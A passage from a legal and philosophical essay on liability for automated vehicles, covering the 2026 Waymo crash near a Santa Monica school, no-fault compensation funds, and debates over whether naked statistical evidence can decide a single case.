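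*McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) seems at first to supply that idea. Warren McCleskey, a Black man, had been sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer. He relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases, which found that, after adjustment for other factors, defendants charged with killing white people were 4.3 times as likely to be sentenced to death as those charged with killing Black people. The Supreme Court assumed that the study was sound but refused, again by five to four, to infer from it that anyone had discriminated in McCleskey's own case. The same reasoning may mean that a good average cannot disprove wrongdoing in a single case.

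This argument is weaker than it looks. A different jury decides each capital case, while the same software drives every car in a fleet, so a fleet's record is probably better evidence about one crash than Georgia's record was about one jury. The Court also demanded unusually strong proof to protect discretion in criminal justice, and acknowledged that it accepts statistical proof of discrimination in some other settings, including employment. Anyone who thinks Georgia's figures should have helped McCleskey can hardly cite his defeat as a model for handling group figures. *Teal* supports the second view much better.

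### Moving risk onto other people

Risk transfer raises a separate objection, because a fleet that shifts risk from one group of road users to another can be unfair even if no single taxi drives carelessly. Koopman and Widen quote Goodall's example of an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives on balance but may still be unacceptable. They also cite a 2020 European Commission report which recommended that no category of road user should face a higher risk than before. Totals conceal such shifts, and RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, similarly warned the government that aggregate comparisons risk "masking important differences".

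Early deployment can also shift risk between generations. If today's road users face extra danger so that developers can learn faster, the benefit goes mostly to future road users. The RAND case for early release avoids this problem only because it assumes cars that are already 10 percent safer than human drivers when they go on sale.

The standard reply is that a victim's group may be worse off even though everyone's risk, judged in advance, fell. Suppose the old taxis injured 70 passengers and 30 pedestrians a year, and the new ones injure 5 passengers and 35 pedestrians. More pedestrians are injured, but most residents both walk and take taxis, and a resident who does each an average amount is 60 percent less likely to be injured. Someone who walks an average amount is worse off only if they take taxis less than a thirteenth as often as the average resident. Before knowing who would get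 hurt, nearly everyone in the city should prefer the new fleet.

This answer works for most adults, but not for people who are nearly always on the pavement, such as children or those who cannot afford taxis. It also defends only the decision to deploy. The same residents, asked in advance, would have preferred the fleet with the braking fix installed, so their agreement to the new taxis does not excuse leaving the fix out.

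### The crash in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. Waymo's public response relied on a detailed comparison with what a human would have done in this incident, so it addressed the question that Koopman and Widen think matters.

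Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* that the girl suddenly came out from behind a tall SUV. The car detected her at once and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it hit her. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour.

Waymo got the second number from a counterfactual driver model, a simulation of what an attentive human driver would have done in the same situation. In outline, the analyst reconstructs the scene and replaces the automated car's response with that of a simulated driver who is sober and always watching the hazard. This driver takes a moment to react once the danger is visible, then brakes. The model calculates whether the car still hits the person, and how fast. A small difference in reaction time can greatly change the impact speed. If both drivers braked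 equally hard, the automated car would have had to brake about 0.3 seconds sooner to hit the person at 6 miles per hour instead of 14.

The simulated driver is better than the average human, who sometimes looks away. But Koopman objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the model covers only what happens once the child is visible. It leaves out whether a careful driver would already have slowed down for a street full of children. If the automated car approached too fast, the simulated human in effect does too.

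A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Assume that a human takes one second to react and then brakes hard, losing about 16 miles per hour of speed each second. Waymo's figure of 14 miles per hour then implies that the girl came into view about 29 feet before the point of impact. Keeping that distance the same and changing only the speed of approach gives these results:

| Human driver's speed when the girl appears | Result |
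|---|---|
| 17 mph | Hits her at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Hits her at about 8 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops about 2 feet short |
| 10 mph | Stops about 10 feet short |

Reaction times from 0.7 to 1.5 seconds give the same pattern, with a collision at 15 miles per hour and none at 13. The Waymo car would have needed to slow down even less, because braking that takes a car from 17 to 6 miles per hour would stop one doing just under 16 over the same distance. The calculation is crude, and a slower car would also have arrived later, when the girl was somewhere else. Still, Waymo's comparison makes its car look clearly better than a human, but a driver who had approached only four miles per hour slower would probably not have hit her.

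Whether a careful driver would have gone slower depends on the scene. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives preliminary facts from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes but does not regulate cars. The car had just dropped off a passenger at a stop sign in front of the school and turned left. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The crash happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mile-per-hour zone. The NTSB confirmed the speed of 17 miles per hour but gave no speed at impact, so the figure of under 6 comes only from Waymo.

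Several facts favor the company. The car was going 8 miles per hour under the limit. Police said the girl had crossed outside an available crosswalk and away from a crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. William Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that the collision would have been much worse at a higher speed. He may well be right about typical drivers, but the British benchmark and Koopman's both use a careful driver as the standard.

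Other facts suggest that the situation called for more caution. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the document that opened the regulator's investigation, mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Koopman told Axios in *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of the school drop-off and avoided the need for a panic stop, or taken another route. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, asked Waymo to release the video, partly to show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

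Santa Monica Next inferred in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* that the car had probably been breaking the 15-mile-per-hour limit moments earlier. That is possible, but the car had just turned from a stop, and it could also have reached 17 miles per hour by accelerating gently after leaving the zone.

NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given how close it was to the school at drop-off time. It is also examining how Waymo's system is meant to behave around schools, including whether it obeys speed limits, and what the company did after the impact. These questions start before the girl became visible, so the 14-mile-per-hour figure cannot answer them. (NHTSA has a separate inquiry into Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, described in Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*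 (2026).)

The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released its preliminary facts in March 2026, and its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* (2026) still listed the case as ongoing in April. Neither agency appears to have published a finding since. On the facts so far, the case for expecting a slower approach looks fairly strong, because the car had just stopped in front of the school and was beside a queue of vehicles that could hide a child. But hindsight makes any speed look too fast after a child is hurt. A better test would be to measure how fast careful drivers pass that queue on an ordinary school morning and start the simulated driver at that speed.

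## Third view: allow the system and pay those it harms

People who hold the third view think that a good safety record may be an excellent reason to keep a fleet on the road, but that the company should still pay the people it injures. They don't think compensation should depend on questions like how fast a careful driver would pass a queue of cars outside a school, which a court might have to answer to decide whether Waymo's car drove carelessly in Santa Monica.

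The argument for making a blameless company pay is mostly about who benefits. Riders get their trips and the company gets its fares, while the 40 people injured in the toy city bear part of the burden. If the company compensates them and raises fares to cover it, the cost falls on the people who use the service. This seems fair to pedestrians who never chose to take part. But the same argument applies to human-driven taxis, which also injure people predictably, and the law mostly doesn't make their drivers pay when they aren't at fault.

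### A fund that manufacturers pay for

Abraham and Rabin call their version "manufacturer enterprise responsibility". Makers of highly automated vehicles, meaning those that don't need a human ready to take over, would pay into a federal fund. The fund would compensate passengers, pedestrians and cyclists for bodily injuries "arising out of the operation" of a vehicle. A victim would file a claim through the vehicle owner's insurer without proving a defect, and an administrative judge would settle any dispute.

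The fund would cover nearly all medical costs, up to $1 million in lost wages, and up to $500,000 for pain and suffering from a lasting injury. The family of someone killed could receive up to $1 million. In exchange, victims would lose the right to sue the manufacturer over a defect, but they could still seek punitive damages where state law allows.

Abraham and Rabin would drop the defect requirement because they expect it to become very expensive to litigate. It is hard to define a reasonable alternative design for software that keeps learning from driving data. They also think their scheme would do more for safety. The fund would charge manufacturers by market share until it had enough data to charge each one by the number and severity of claims involving its vehicles. A manufacturer would then save money by preventing injuries, including those that existing technology cannot prevent,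 so it would have a reason to develop better technology.

The scheme would start only when about a quarter of registered vehicles were highly automated, so it offers nothing to people injured now. It would also still require some decisions about responsibility. Abraham and Rabin would not compensate a pedestrian who stepped directly in front of a vehicle, because they would not count her injury as arising out of its operation. They expect such cases to be rare, but the girl in Santa Monica came out from behind an SUV, and the fund might have to decide how far she was responsible for the collision.

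The toy pedestrian might also have trouble collecting from the fund. It would not cover injuries caused by an owner's negligence, such as a failure to install a software update, and Abraham and Rabin would let victims sue a ride-hailing company for that kind of failure. The taxi company in her case wrote the braking fix and also owned the taxi that lacked it, so on a strict reading she would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim in court. *Commuting to Mars*, a published response to the proposal, calls the scheme sensible for the way people use cars today but warns that it could fail if that changes. Robotaxis owned by their developers may be such a change.

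### Charging the company without paying the victim

Steven Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, would also charge for every crash, but would send the money to the state. He argues in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) that the risk of accidents would be about the same under ordinary strict liability as with no liability.

His example in the 2019 working-paper version is a collision between two driverless cars that costs each owner $25,000, for a total cost to society of $50,000.

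1. With no liability, each owner bears a loss of $25,000.
2. Under ordinary strict liability, each manufacturer pays the other car's owner $25,000 and recovers the money from its own customers through a charge per mile. Each owner receives compensation for the crash but has paid $25,000 in charges, so the crash still costs each side $25,000.
3. If the manufacturers pay the state instead, each owner pays the same charges and also bears a loss of $25,000. Each side now faces the full $50,000.

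The difference affects which cars people buy. Suppose a $1,000 safety improvement would prevent 0.025 crashes on average. It saves society $1,250, so it is worth buying, but an owner who bears only half the cost of a crash saves only $625 and won't buy it. Under Shavell's rule, the owner saves the full $1,250. The charge per mile also discourages unnecessary travel, which a negligence rule doesn't do for cars that are already safe enough.

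There would be no claimant, and the state would only have to establish that a crash happened and how much harm it did. Both sides would have a motive to hide a crash, since neither would receive anything for reporting it, but Shavell expects the cars' electronic records to prevent this. Victims would rely on their own insurance, which he considers a cheaper way to compensate people than lawsuits. He proposes no cap on what a company pays.

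This argument is good for collisions between cars but much weaker when a taxi hits a pedestrian. She suffers nearly all the harm, so a company that compensates her in full already faces the full cost of the crash. Shavell accepts that ordinary strict liability may work tolerably well when those who cause accidents and those who suffer them are different groups, provided victims must also take care. There seems little reason to deny the pedestrian compensation, particularly if she has no insurance.

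### The vaccine program

The United States has run a scheme of this general kind for childhood vaccines since the late 1980s. Congress created it because lawsuits were driving manufacturers away. Plaintiffs filed only nine product liability suits over the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine between 1978 and 1981. By the mid-1980s, they were filing more than 200 a year. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market, and the third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011).

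A tax on each vaccine dose pays for the program. PolicyRisk gives the basic rate as 75 cents and reports a $250,000 cap on awards for pain and suffering. Families receive $250,000 for a death. A claimant does not have to show that the vaccine was defective. If she has an injury on an official list, and it appeared within the listed time after vaccination, the government must pay unless it can prove that something else caused the injury. For any other injury, she must prove that the vaccine caused it.

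Claimants must go to the program first. They can reject its decision and sue, but the law limits what they can sue over. Hannah Bruesewitz was six months old when she received a vaccine in April 1992. She began having seizures within 24 hours and had more than 100 over the next month. After the program rejected her claim, her parents sued the manufacturer's owner, Wyeth, arguing that the vaccine's design was defective.

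The Supreme Court ruled against them by six votes to two. The 1986 law protects manufacturers from liability for side effects that were "unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and carried proper warnings. The majority reasoned that a different design could always have avoided a side effect, so the word "unavoidable" would mean nothing if plaintiffs could challenge the design. The dissenters would have called a side effect unavoidable only if no other feasible design could have eliminated it without compromising the vaccine's cost and usefulness. People can still sue over bad manufacturing and, in some cases, over inadequate warnings.

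A similar rule for taxis would bar the pedestrian's design claim about the braking fix but pay her from a fund. Utah's 2026 law gives manufacturers much of the same protection, apparently without creating a fund.

The vaccine tax gives manufacturers little reason to improve a design, because a company whose vaccine injures fewer people pays the same rate. The Court thought regulators could push manufacturers to improve instead, by monitoring side effects, promoting safer vaccines and revoking licenses. That arrangement is reasonable for products that a regulator approves one at a time, but it would be riskier for driving software, which companies can change every few weeks and can sell in much of the United States without federal approval.

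### What the operator pays

Suppose an injury in the toy city costs $500,000, more than assumed earlier. The old taxis caused $50 million of harm a year and the new fleet causes $20 million, so the city is $30 million better off. Suppose 10 of the fleet's 40 victims can prove negligence. For the fund, assume a second fleet of the same size injures 80 people. The table ignores legal costs and caps.

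| Rule | The operator pays | Its victims receive | It saves by preventing 10 injuries that were nobody's fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $5 million | $5 million | Nothing |
| Strict liability | $20 million | $20 million | $5 million |
| Strict liability to the state | $20 million | Nothing, except from their own insurance | $5 million |
| Fund, charging by market share | $30 million | $20 million | $2.5 million |
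| Fund, charging by each fleet's own claims | $20 million | $20 million | $5 million |

A new sensor that would prevent those 10 injuries for $3 million a year is clearly worth installing. But a company would lose money on it under negligence, and also under a fund that charged by market share, where the safer fleet would already be paying $10 million of its rival's costs. The change to charging by claims is therefore very important to Abraham and Rabin's scheme.

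Strict liability can still keep a beneficial fleet off the road. Assume the new taxis cost $8 million a year more to run than the old ones, so the switch is worth $22 million a year to the city. If the old drivers and their insurers had been paying for all 100 injuries, they would have spent $50 million. The new company would spend $28 million on injuries and extra running costs, so it would gain the same $22 million as the city.

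But suppose the old drivers paid only $15 million, covering 30 of the 100 injuries, because the other victims couldn't prove fault or the drivers had too little insurance. The new company would still have to spend $28 million, putting it $13 million a year, or 65 cents a mile, behind a more dangerous competitor. It might well give up. Under negligence, it would spend $13 million and come out $2 million ahead.

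The company is at a financial disadvantage here because it pays for all the harm it does but collects nothing for most of the harm it prevents. One could fix this by charging the company less or by charging more for human driving. Kyle Logue, writing for the Cato Institute, proposes making manufacturers responsible for crashes involving any car, including those that people drive.

Vaccine makers were in a worse position than the taxi company. Nobody had been paying compensation for whooping cough, so a manufacturer whose vaccine prevented the disease but caused a much smaller number of injuries had no competitor with higher liability costs. The collapse of the vaccine market is therefore weaker evidence about cars than it first appears.

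Abraham and Rabin expect their scheme to have a minimal effect on the development of automated vehicles, because the profits will be large and the levy will be more predictable than lawsuits. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, call manufacturers' concerns about liability one of the greatest roadblocks to faster deployment and conclude that the concerns are justified. Who is right probably depends a lot on how much human drivers and their insurers pay in the same market.

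### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union's new rules resemble the third view, but they still require the product to be defective. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable and treats software and AI systems as products. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). It covers harm to people but not money that an AI agent loses for its user, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out.

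A product is defective under the Directive if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how people will foreseeably use the product and whether it can keep learning after its sale. The Directive doesn't make a low overall accident rate a defense. A company could still offer its record as evidence of how much safety the public can expect, which might help against a claim that the whole system was too dangerous to sell. The record should help much less against a claim by the pedestrian in the toy example, because people are surely entitled to expect a taxi to brake for someone it detected three seconds earlier.

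The braking fix would not prove her case by itself, because under the Directive a product isn't defective merely because a better version or an update exists. But a manufacturer can be liable for failing to provide safety updates while it controls the software, as Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung*. The Directive also lets courts order a company to disclose the evidence it has, and requires them to presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

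Each member state has to put these rules into national law, and not all will be ready. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, tells German readers that the new law covers apps, software and AI from December 9 and allows claims for lost data. In Austria, Januschewsky reported on December 4 that consultation on a draft had closed on November 12 but that parliament still had no government bill. An EU directive generally gives an injured person no direct claim against a private company, so Austrian claimants may have to wait. (EU lawmakers are also divided over whether to revive separate rules on AI liability, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.)

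### What a payment leaves unsettled

A victim may want more than money. If a fund pays the pedestrian without an investigation into why the taxi failed to brake, nobody has to admit that the company left out the fix, and the public may never hear about it. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over its logs and emails.

One reply is that lawsuits often don't expose preventable causes either, since most end in settlements. Abraham and Rabin would also keep punitive damages for the worst conduct and let buyers see each model's safety record and past payments to the fund. These figures would be useful, but totals could hide a preventable cause. A fund could solve much of this problem by requiring the company to file the vehicle's log with every claim and by publishing its findings.

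The savings in legal costs may be smaller than supporters hope. Abraham and Rabin cite a 1986 study in which injured people received only 52 percent of what all parties spent on car accident cases. But they also cite a later estimate that a true no-fault system would reduce overhead only from 33 to 26 percent. At those rates, delivering $20 million to the fleet's victims would cost about $27 million instead of $30 million. A fund would also pay many people who now receive nothing, so its total cost could easily be higher.

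A no-fault scheme can still involve disputes about causation and turn most people away. The vaccine program had decided 26,670 petitions by August 2026 and dismissed 13,360 of them, according to the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA, 2026), which administers it. The law sets a 240-day deadline for most initial decisions, but the Bruesewitz family filed in April 1995 and got theirs in December 2002. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) shows that a separate federal program for injuries from emergency medical countermeasures had found only 149 of 8,004 decided claims eligible by June 2026.

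Car crashes should cause fewer disputes of this kind, because a log can usually show whether a taxi hit someone and how hard. But it can't show whether the person's back already hurt, and it may not help much if a cyclist fell while swerving to avoid a taxi that never touched him.

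## Does a population rate say anything about one incident?

When compensation depends on fault, a court has to decide how one taxi drove on one occasion, but a company using the aggregate defense offers a rate instead. Legal scholars and philosophers have argued for decades about the closely related question of whether a court may hold someone liable based on a frequency alone. Nearly all of their examples use statistics to blame a defendant, and only some of the arguments still apply when a company uses statistics to excuse itself.

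### The bus in Winthrop

At about one in the morning on February 6, 1941, a woman was driving along Main Street in Winthrop, Massachusetts, when a bus came toward her at about 40 miles per hour. It forced her to the right, and she hit a parked car. She could describe the bus only as a "great big, long, wide affair". She sued Rapid Transit, the only company with a franchise to run a bus line on that street.

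The trial judge ordered a verdict for the company, and the state's highest court agreed. Justice Spalding wrote for the court in *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc* (1945) that private or chartered buses could also have used the street. At most, the "mathematical chances" somewhat favored the plaintiff's claim. That was not enough, because the evidence must produce actual belief in a claim, even if some doubts remain.

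The evidence in *Smith* contained no percentages, but scholars later invented cases that do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) describes three well-known ones:

- In Laurence Tribe's Blue Bus case, a bus runs down Mrs. Brown, who is color-blind, and nobody else sees it happen. The Blue Bus company owns 80 percent of the buses in town and Red Bus owns the rest.
- In L. Jonathan Cohen's gatecrasher case, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid. There are no tickets and no useful witnesses. The organizers sue one spectator, who has a 50.1 percent chance of being a gatecrasher.
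- In Charles Nesson's prisoner case, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard kill a guard and one takes no part. Prosecutors charge one of the 100 with nothing to show which kind he is.

The first two claims are more likely true than not, which seems to be all the civil standard requires. A 99 percent chance of guilt is probably higher than the chance in many trials that end in conviction. Yet most people who consider these cases think a verdict against the defendant would be wrong, and mock jurors in experiments are also reluctant to reach one. If the rodeo organizers could win against one spectator on this evidence, they could win against all 1,000, including the 499 who had paid.

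Evidence of this kind, which gives only a frequency in a group, is called naked statistical evidence. Individualized evidence, such as an eyewitness report or a vehicle log, is tied to the event in dispute. But it isn't obvious why the difference matters. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two versions of the bus case. In one, Blue Bus owns 70 percent of the buses. In the other, a witness who is right about 70 percent of the time says that the bus was blue. Courts will generally accept the witness and reject the market share, although a verdict against Blue Bus has a 30 percent chance of being wrong in either version.

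### What the statistics might lack

Judith Jarvis Thomson suggested in 1986 that statistical evidence lacks a causal link to the incident. If a blue bus hit Mrs. Brown, that would help explain why a witness reported a blue bus, but not why the blue bus company owns 80 percent of the buses. Ross notes in *Recent Work on the Proof Paradox* that many later views are indebted to hers.

A causal link between the evidence and the offense isn't enough, though. *Statistical Evidence* (Enoch and Fisher, 2013) discusses statistics about which groups commit the most crime. Being young may help cause some crimes, so a defendant's age could be causally connected to the offense, but courts don't convict a man because he is young. In that case the evidence would help cause the crime, whereas with a witness's report the crime helps cause the evidence.

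Enoch and colleagues explain what a witness adds with the idea of sensitivity. Evidence is sensitive if it would probably have been different had the fact been otherwise. Someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets can't know from the odds alone that it has lost, however long they are, but can know by checking the winning number in a newspaper, even if misprints make the chance of error the same either way. If the ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed its number, but the odds would have been the same. Similarly, if a red bus had hit Mrs. Brown, a decent witness probably wouldn't have reported a blue one, but Blue Bus would still have owned most of the buses.

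Sensitivity also explains why courts accept DNA matches, even though experts present them as statistics. If the defendant had never been at the scene, investigators would almost certainly not have found matching DNA there.

Ross raises the difficulty that a false verdict can never be sensitive. If several convincing witnesses all happen to be mistaken, a court that believes them seems to have judged properly, but its verdict fails the sensitivity test because it would have been the same whether or not the claim was true.

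Enoch and colleagues raise a deeper problem with their own idea. They ask readers to choose between two criminal justice systems for their children to live under. Courts in the first convict only on sensitive evidence, while courts in the second are less strict about the kind of evidence but convict fewer innocent people. It would be strange to choose the first, so sensitivity may explain why people distrust naked statistics without giving courts a good reason to do the same.

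Martin Smith's account relies on what he calls normic support. Evidence gives a claim this support if, given the evidence, the claim's being false would need a special explanation. If the witness was wrong about the bus, there should be some reason, such as bad light or a lie. If Blue Bus owns 80 percent of the buses and the bus was red, there is nothing to explain, because one bus in five is red. Enoch and colleagues reply that it is hard to say what calls for explanation, and that an unexplained mistake hurts its victim as much as an explained one. Smith also treats a DNA match from a database search, with no other evidence, much like the bus figure. This is hard to reconcile with the decisions of American appeals courts that have let such matches support a conviction.

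Sarah Moss thinks that legal proof requires knowledge. In a civil case, jurors must be at least 50 percent confident that the defendant is liable, and that confidence must itself count as knowledge. Fried (2022), in *Statistical evidence and the criminal verdict asymmetry*, applies the idea to the prison yard. As long as the defendant might be the one innocent prisoner, the jury doesn't know that he is guilty, so it shouldn't declare him guilty. This fits the way we understand verdicts, since it would be odd for a jury to announce that a man might be innocent and then find him guilty. But the view faces the same objection as sensitivity, because a court that requires knowledge may have to accept more mistakes.

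### Why buy a ticket?

Enoch and colleagues argue for distrusting naked statistics because of how they affect incentives, adapting Chris Sanchirico's work on evidence of bad character. John is outside a stadium deciding whether to buy a ticket or sneak in, and 98 percent of the crowd have sneaked in. If courts convict on that figure, they will convict John whether he pays or not. If only a few people have sneaked in, the same kind of evidence will protect him even if he is one of them. Either way, the law gives him almost no reason to buy a ticket.

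This explains why sensitivity seemed important. Before deciding, John wants to know whether paying will keep him out of trouble. At his trial, someone could ask whether he would have been convicted if he had paid. These are the same question at different times, and relying on naked statistics leads to the wrong answer both times.

The argument applies to companies as well. If courts blamed Blue Bus for every accident that nobody could trace, Blue Bus would pay for all of them, including those Red Bus caused. Neither company would gain much in those cases by training its drivers better.

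There are exceptions. John might keep his ticket as proof, which would restore some of his reason to buy one. And a man deciding whether to kill his wife knows that if he doesn't, probably nobody will, so there will be no trial at which statistics about husbands could be used against him. Enoch and Fisher accept that the incentive argument would allow those statistics in such a case, which they admit is somewhat counterintuitive.

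### Should courts accept the statistics?

Some writers think the reluctance is a mistake. Krauss (2020), in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, argues that statistical evidence is sufficient for both convictions and civil liability. In a separate paper, Ross argues that courts should sometimes assign liability on statistics alone when any of several companies could have caused an injury and no evidence can show which one did. Denying the victim compensation may then be a serious injustice. The California Supreme Court faced this situation in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), where several companies had sold the same harmful drug, and assigned liability by market share.

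Allen and Smiciklas (2022), in *The Law's Aversion to Naked Statistics and Other Mistakes*, deny that courts are generally reluctant to rely on naked statistics, at least in American law. In their view, courts will base a verdict on such statistics if they are reliable, and scholars have misled themselves with strange hypothetical cases. They also find the argument from deterrence unconvincing.

Some courts have let a population rate support a finding about one incident. In *Kaminsky v. Hertz*, a Michigan appeals court presumed that Hertz owned a yellow truck with a Hertz logo because it owned 90 percent of such trucks. In *Kramer v. Weedhopper of Utah*, a bolt broke on an aircraft that the plaintiff had built from a kit. The kit's seller bought 90 percent of its bolts from one supplier, and an Illinois appeals court held that a jury could infer that the broken bolt came from that supplier.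 The plaintiff in *Smith* may have lost because nobody had shown how often chartered buses used Main Street at night.

Given this disagreement, a critic of the aggregate defense can more usefully ask whether the rate offered is a reliable guide to the fact in dispute. The critic cannot correctly claim that courts refuse to draw conclusions about one event from a rate.

### From blaming to excusing

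In *Smith*, Justice Spalding quoted an earlier case to the effect that the fact that only a minority of men die of cancer would not justify a finding that a particular man did not die of it. By the same reasoning, a low rate of carelessness across a fleet would not justify a finding that a particular taxi was careful.

But the company may not need such a finding. The pedestrian has to prove fault, so the company can win without persuading anyone that its taxi drove well. Enoch and Fisher make a similar point about criminal trials. Jurors must believe the defendant committed the crime to convict him, and that belief can be tested for sensitivity, but they can acquit without believing he is innocent, which leaves no belief to test. If that is right, a defendant who uses statistics to avoid liability doesn't have to meet the sensitivity requirement, and for the same reason probably doesn't have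 to meet the requirements of normic support and knowledge.

Some other arguments against statistical evidence also apply only when it is used against a defendant. According to *Bare Statistical Evidence and the Right to Security*, a state that convicts or penalizes people based on statistics shows too little concern about wrongfully harming them. A verdict for the taxi company doesn't put any defendant at that risk, though it may wrong the pedestrian.

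Enoch and Fisher think criminal courts have a further reason to be generous to defendants, because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. In a civil case, wrongly ruling for either side is about equally bad, so Enoch and Fisher would treat both sides' statistics alike. A company that wants a court to rely on its injury rate should therefore be prepared for plaintiffs to rely on rates too.

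Fried gives the most detailed defense of using statistics in a defendant's favor. Her example is Otis Boone, a young Black man whom two white robbery victims picked out of a police line-up. There was no physical evidence, but he received a 25-year sentence and spent seven years in prison before a second jury learned that he had been miles away. At his first trial, the court had not let the jury hear that people often misidentify members of other races. Fried supposes, for the sake of argument, that 90 percent of such identifications are wrong. That figure would be enough for an acquittal because it would show that the jury could not rely on the only evidence against Boone, even though it would not prove him innocent.

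The pedestrian relies on a log which shows that the taxi detected her and did not brake. The fact that the taxi company's fleet injured 40 people instead of 100 is no reason to doubt that log. To undermine it in Fried's way, the company would need something like evidence that 40 percent of the detections in such logs never happened. If the pedestrian had no evidence of fault at all, she would lose even without the company's statistics.

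The company also probably has better evidence about the incident than its average, so relying on the average is suspicious. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner makes a similar argument about the bus case. He reasons that a plaintiff who offers only market shares either didn't investigate or found that the bus belonged to someone else. A company that has the taxi's log but cites only its fleet average invites the same suspicion. Enoch and Fisher object that Posner's reasoning is circular, because a party has a reason to look for better evidence only if courts already discount statistics. Their objection is fair against his reasoning as a general theory, but it has less force against the taxi company, which doesn't need to look for the log because its own vehicle recorded it.

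Thomson's account is more favorable to the company. Blue Bus's market share has no causal connection to what happened to Mrs. Brown, but the same software produces both the fleet's record and the taxi's driving, and any fault in it can affect both.

The company's position is harder if it bears the burden of proof, as it normally would with an affirmative defense. The fleet would have injured 40 people whether or not this injury was the taxi's fault, so that total doesn't help the company prove that the taxi wasn't at fault. But the company may have to prove something about the fleet instead. Under Utah's law, it must show that the fleet causes fewer injuries than human drivers, and under Geistfeld's test, that the fleet is twice as safe. The fleet's injury rate is direct evidence on both points, so nobody has to infer anything about a single crash. The whole-record view can therefore avoid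 the problem of naked statistics, but its supporters then have to defend asking about the fleet when the lawsuit is about one person's injury.

### Eighty percent safer and probably at fault

If the court does ask about the single crash, the overall crash rate is the wrong statistic to use. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 50 of them through a driver's fault. An automated system covers the same distance and has 20 crashes, 16 of them through software faults. It is 80 percent safer. The chance that a given crash involved fault, if one knows nothing else about it, is

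fault crashes ÷ all crashes

The share of crashes that involve fault is 50 ÷ 100, or 0.5, for human drivers and 16 ÷ 20, or 0.8, for the automated system. So a crash is more likely to involve fault if the automated system was driving, even though it is the safer driver.

The system here has fewer crashes of both kinds than people do, with 16 against 50 caused by fault and 4 against 50 that nobody could have prevented by taking care. But it has cut the blameless crashes by 92 percent and the fault crashes by only 68 percent, so fault accounts for a larger share of those that remain. This could easily happen with real cars. Fast reactions might prevent many crashes that no human could have avoided, leaving software errors as the main cause of the rest.

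The number of miles doesn't appear in the formula because dividing both the fault crashes and the total crashes by the same mileage leaves their ratio unchanged. Tesla's "billions of miles of data" can therefore give a very precise crash rate but no information about how many of the crashes involved fault.

But the share at fault can bear on an individual case, especially a close one. Suppose the log is missing and a witness says the software was at fault. She is right 70 percent of the time, both when the software is at fault and when it isn't, so her testimony multiplies the odds of fault by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3. In each row of the table, the system is 80 percent safer than human drivers.

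| Fault crashes among the system's 20 | Chance of fault before the witness | Chance of fault after the witness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 percent | 21 percent |
| 10 | 50 percent | 70 percent |
| 16 | 80 percent | 90 percent |

A company that was blameless in nearly all its crashes would have a decent statistical argument against an uncertain witness. But it would have to show how it sorted those crashes, which means examining them one at a time. If it can examine the other 19 crashes this way, it can usually examine the disputed one too.

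The pedestrian can't turn the calculation around and sue the taxi company on the figure of 0.8 alone. Blue Bus's share of the buses is also 0.8, and if that isn't enough against Blue Bus, it shouldn't be enough against the taxi company. Perhaps it should be enough if the taxi company has lost the log, because she would then be in much the same position as the victims Ross is worried about.

People who sue are also not a random sample of people who are hurt. If 12 of the 16 victims of software faults sue, but one of the other four does, 12 of the 13 lawsuits, or 92 percent, involve a software fault. A court that started from the share for all crashes would underestimate the chance of fault in the cases that reach it.

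### One known fault

The incentive argument applies almost unchanged to the aggregate defense, since it already covers a person whom statistics protect. John has little reason to buy a ticket if he will be acquitted because the rest of the crowd bought theirs.

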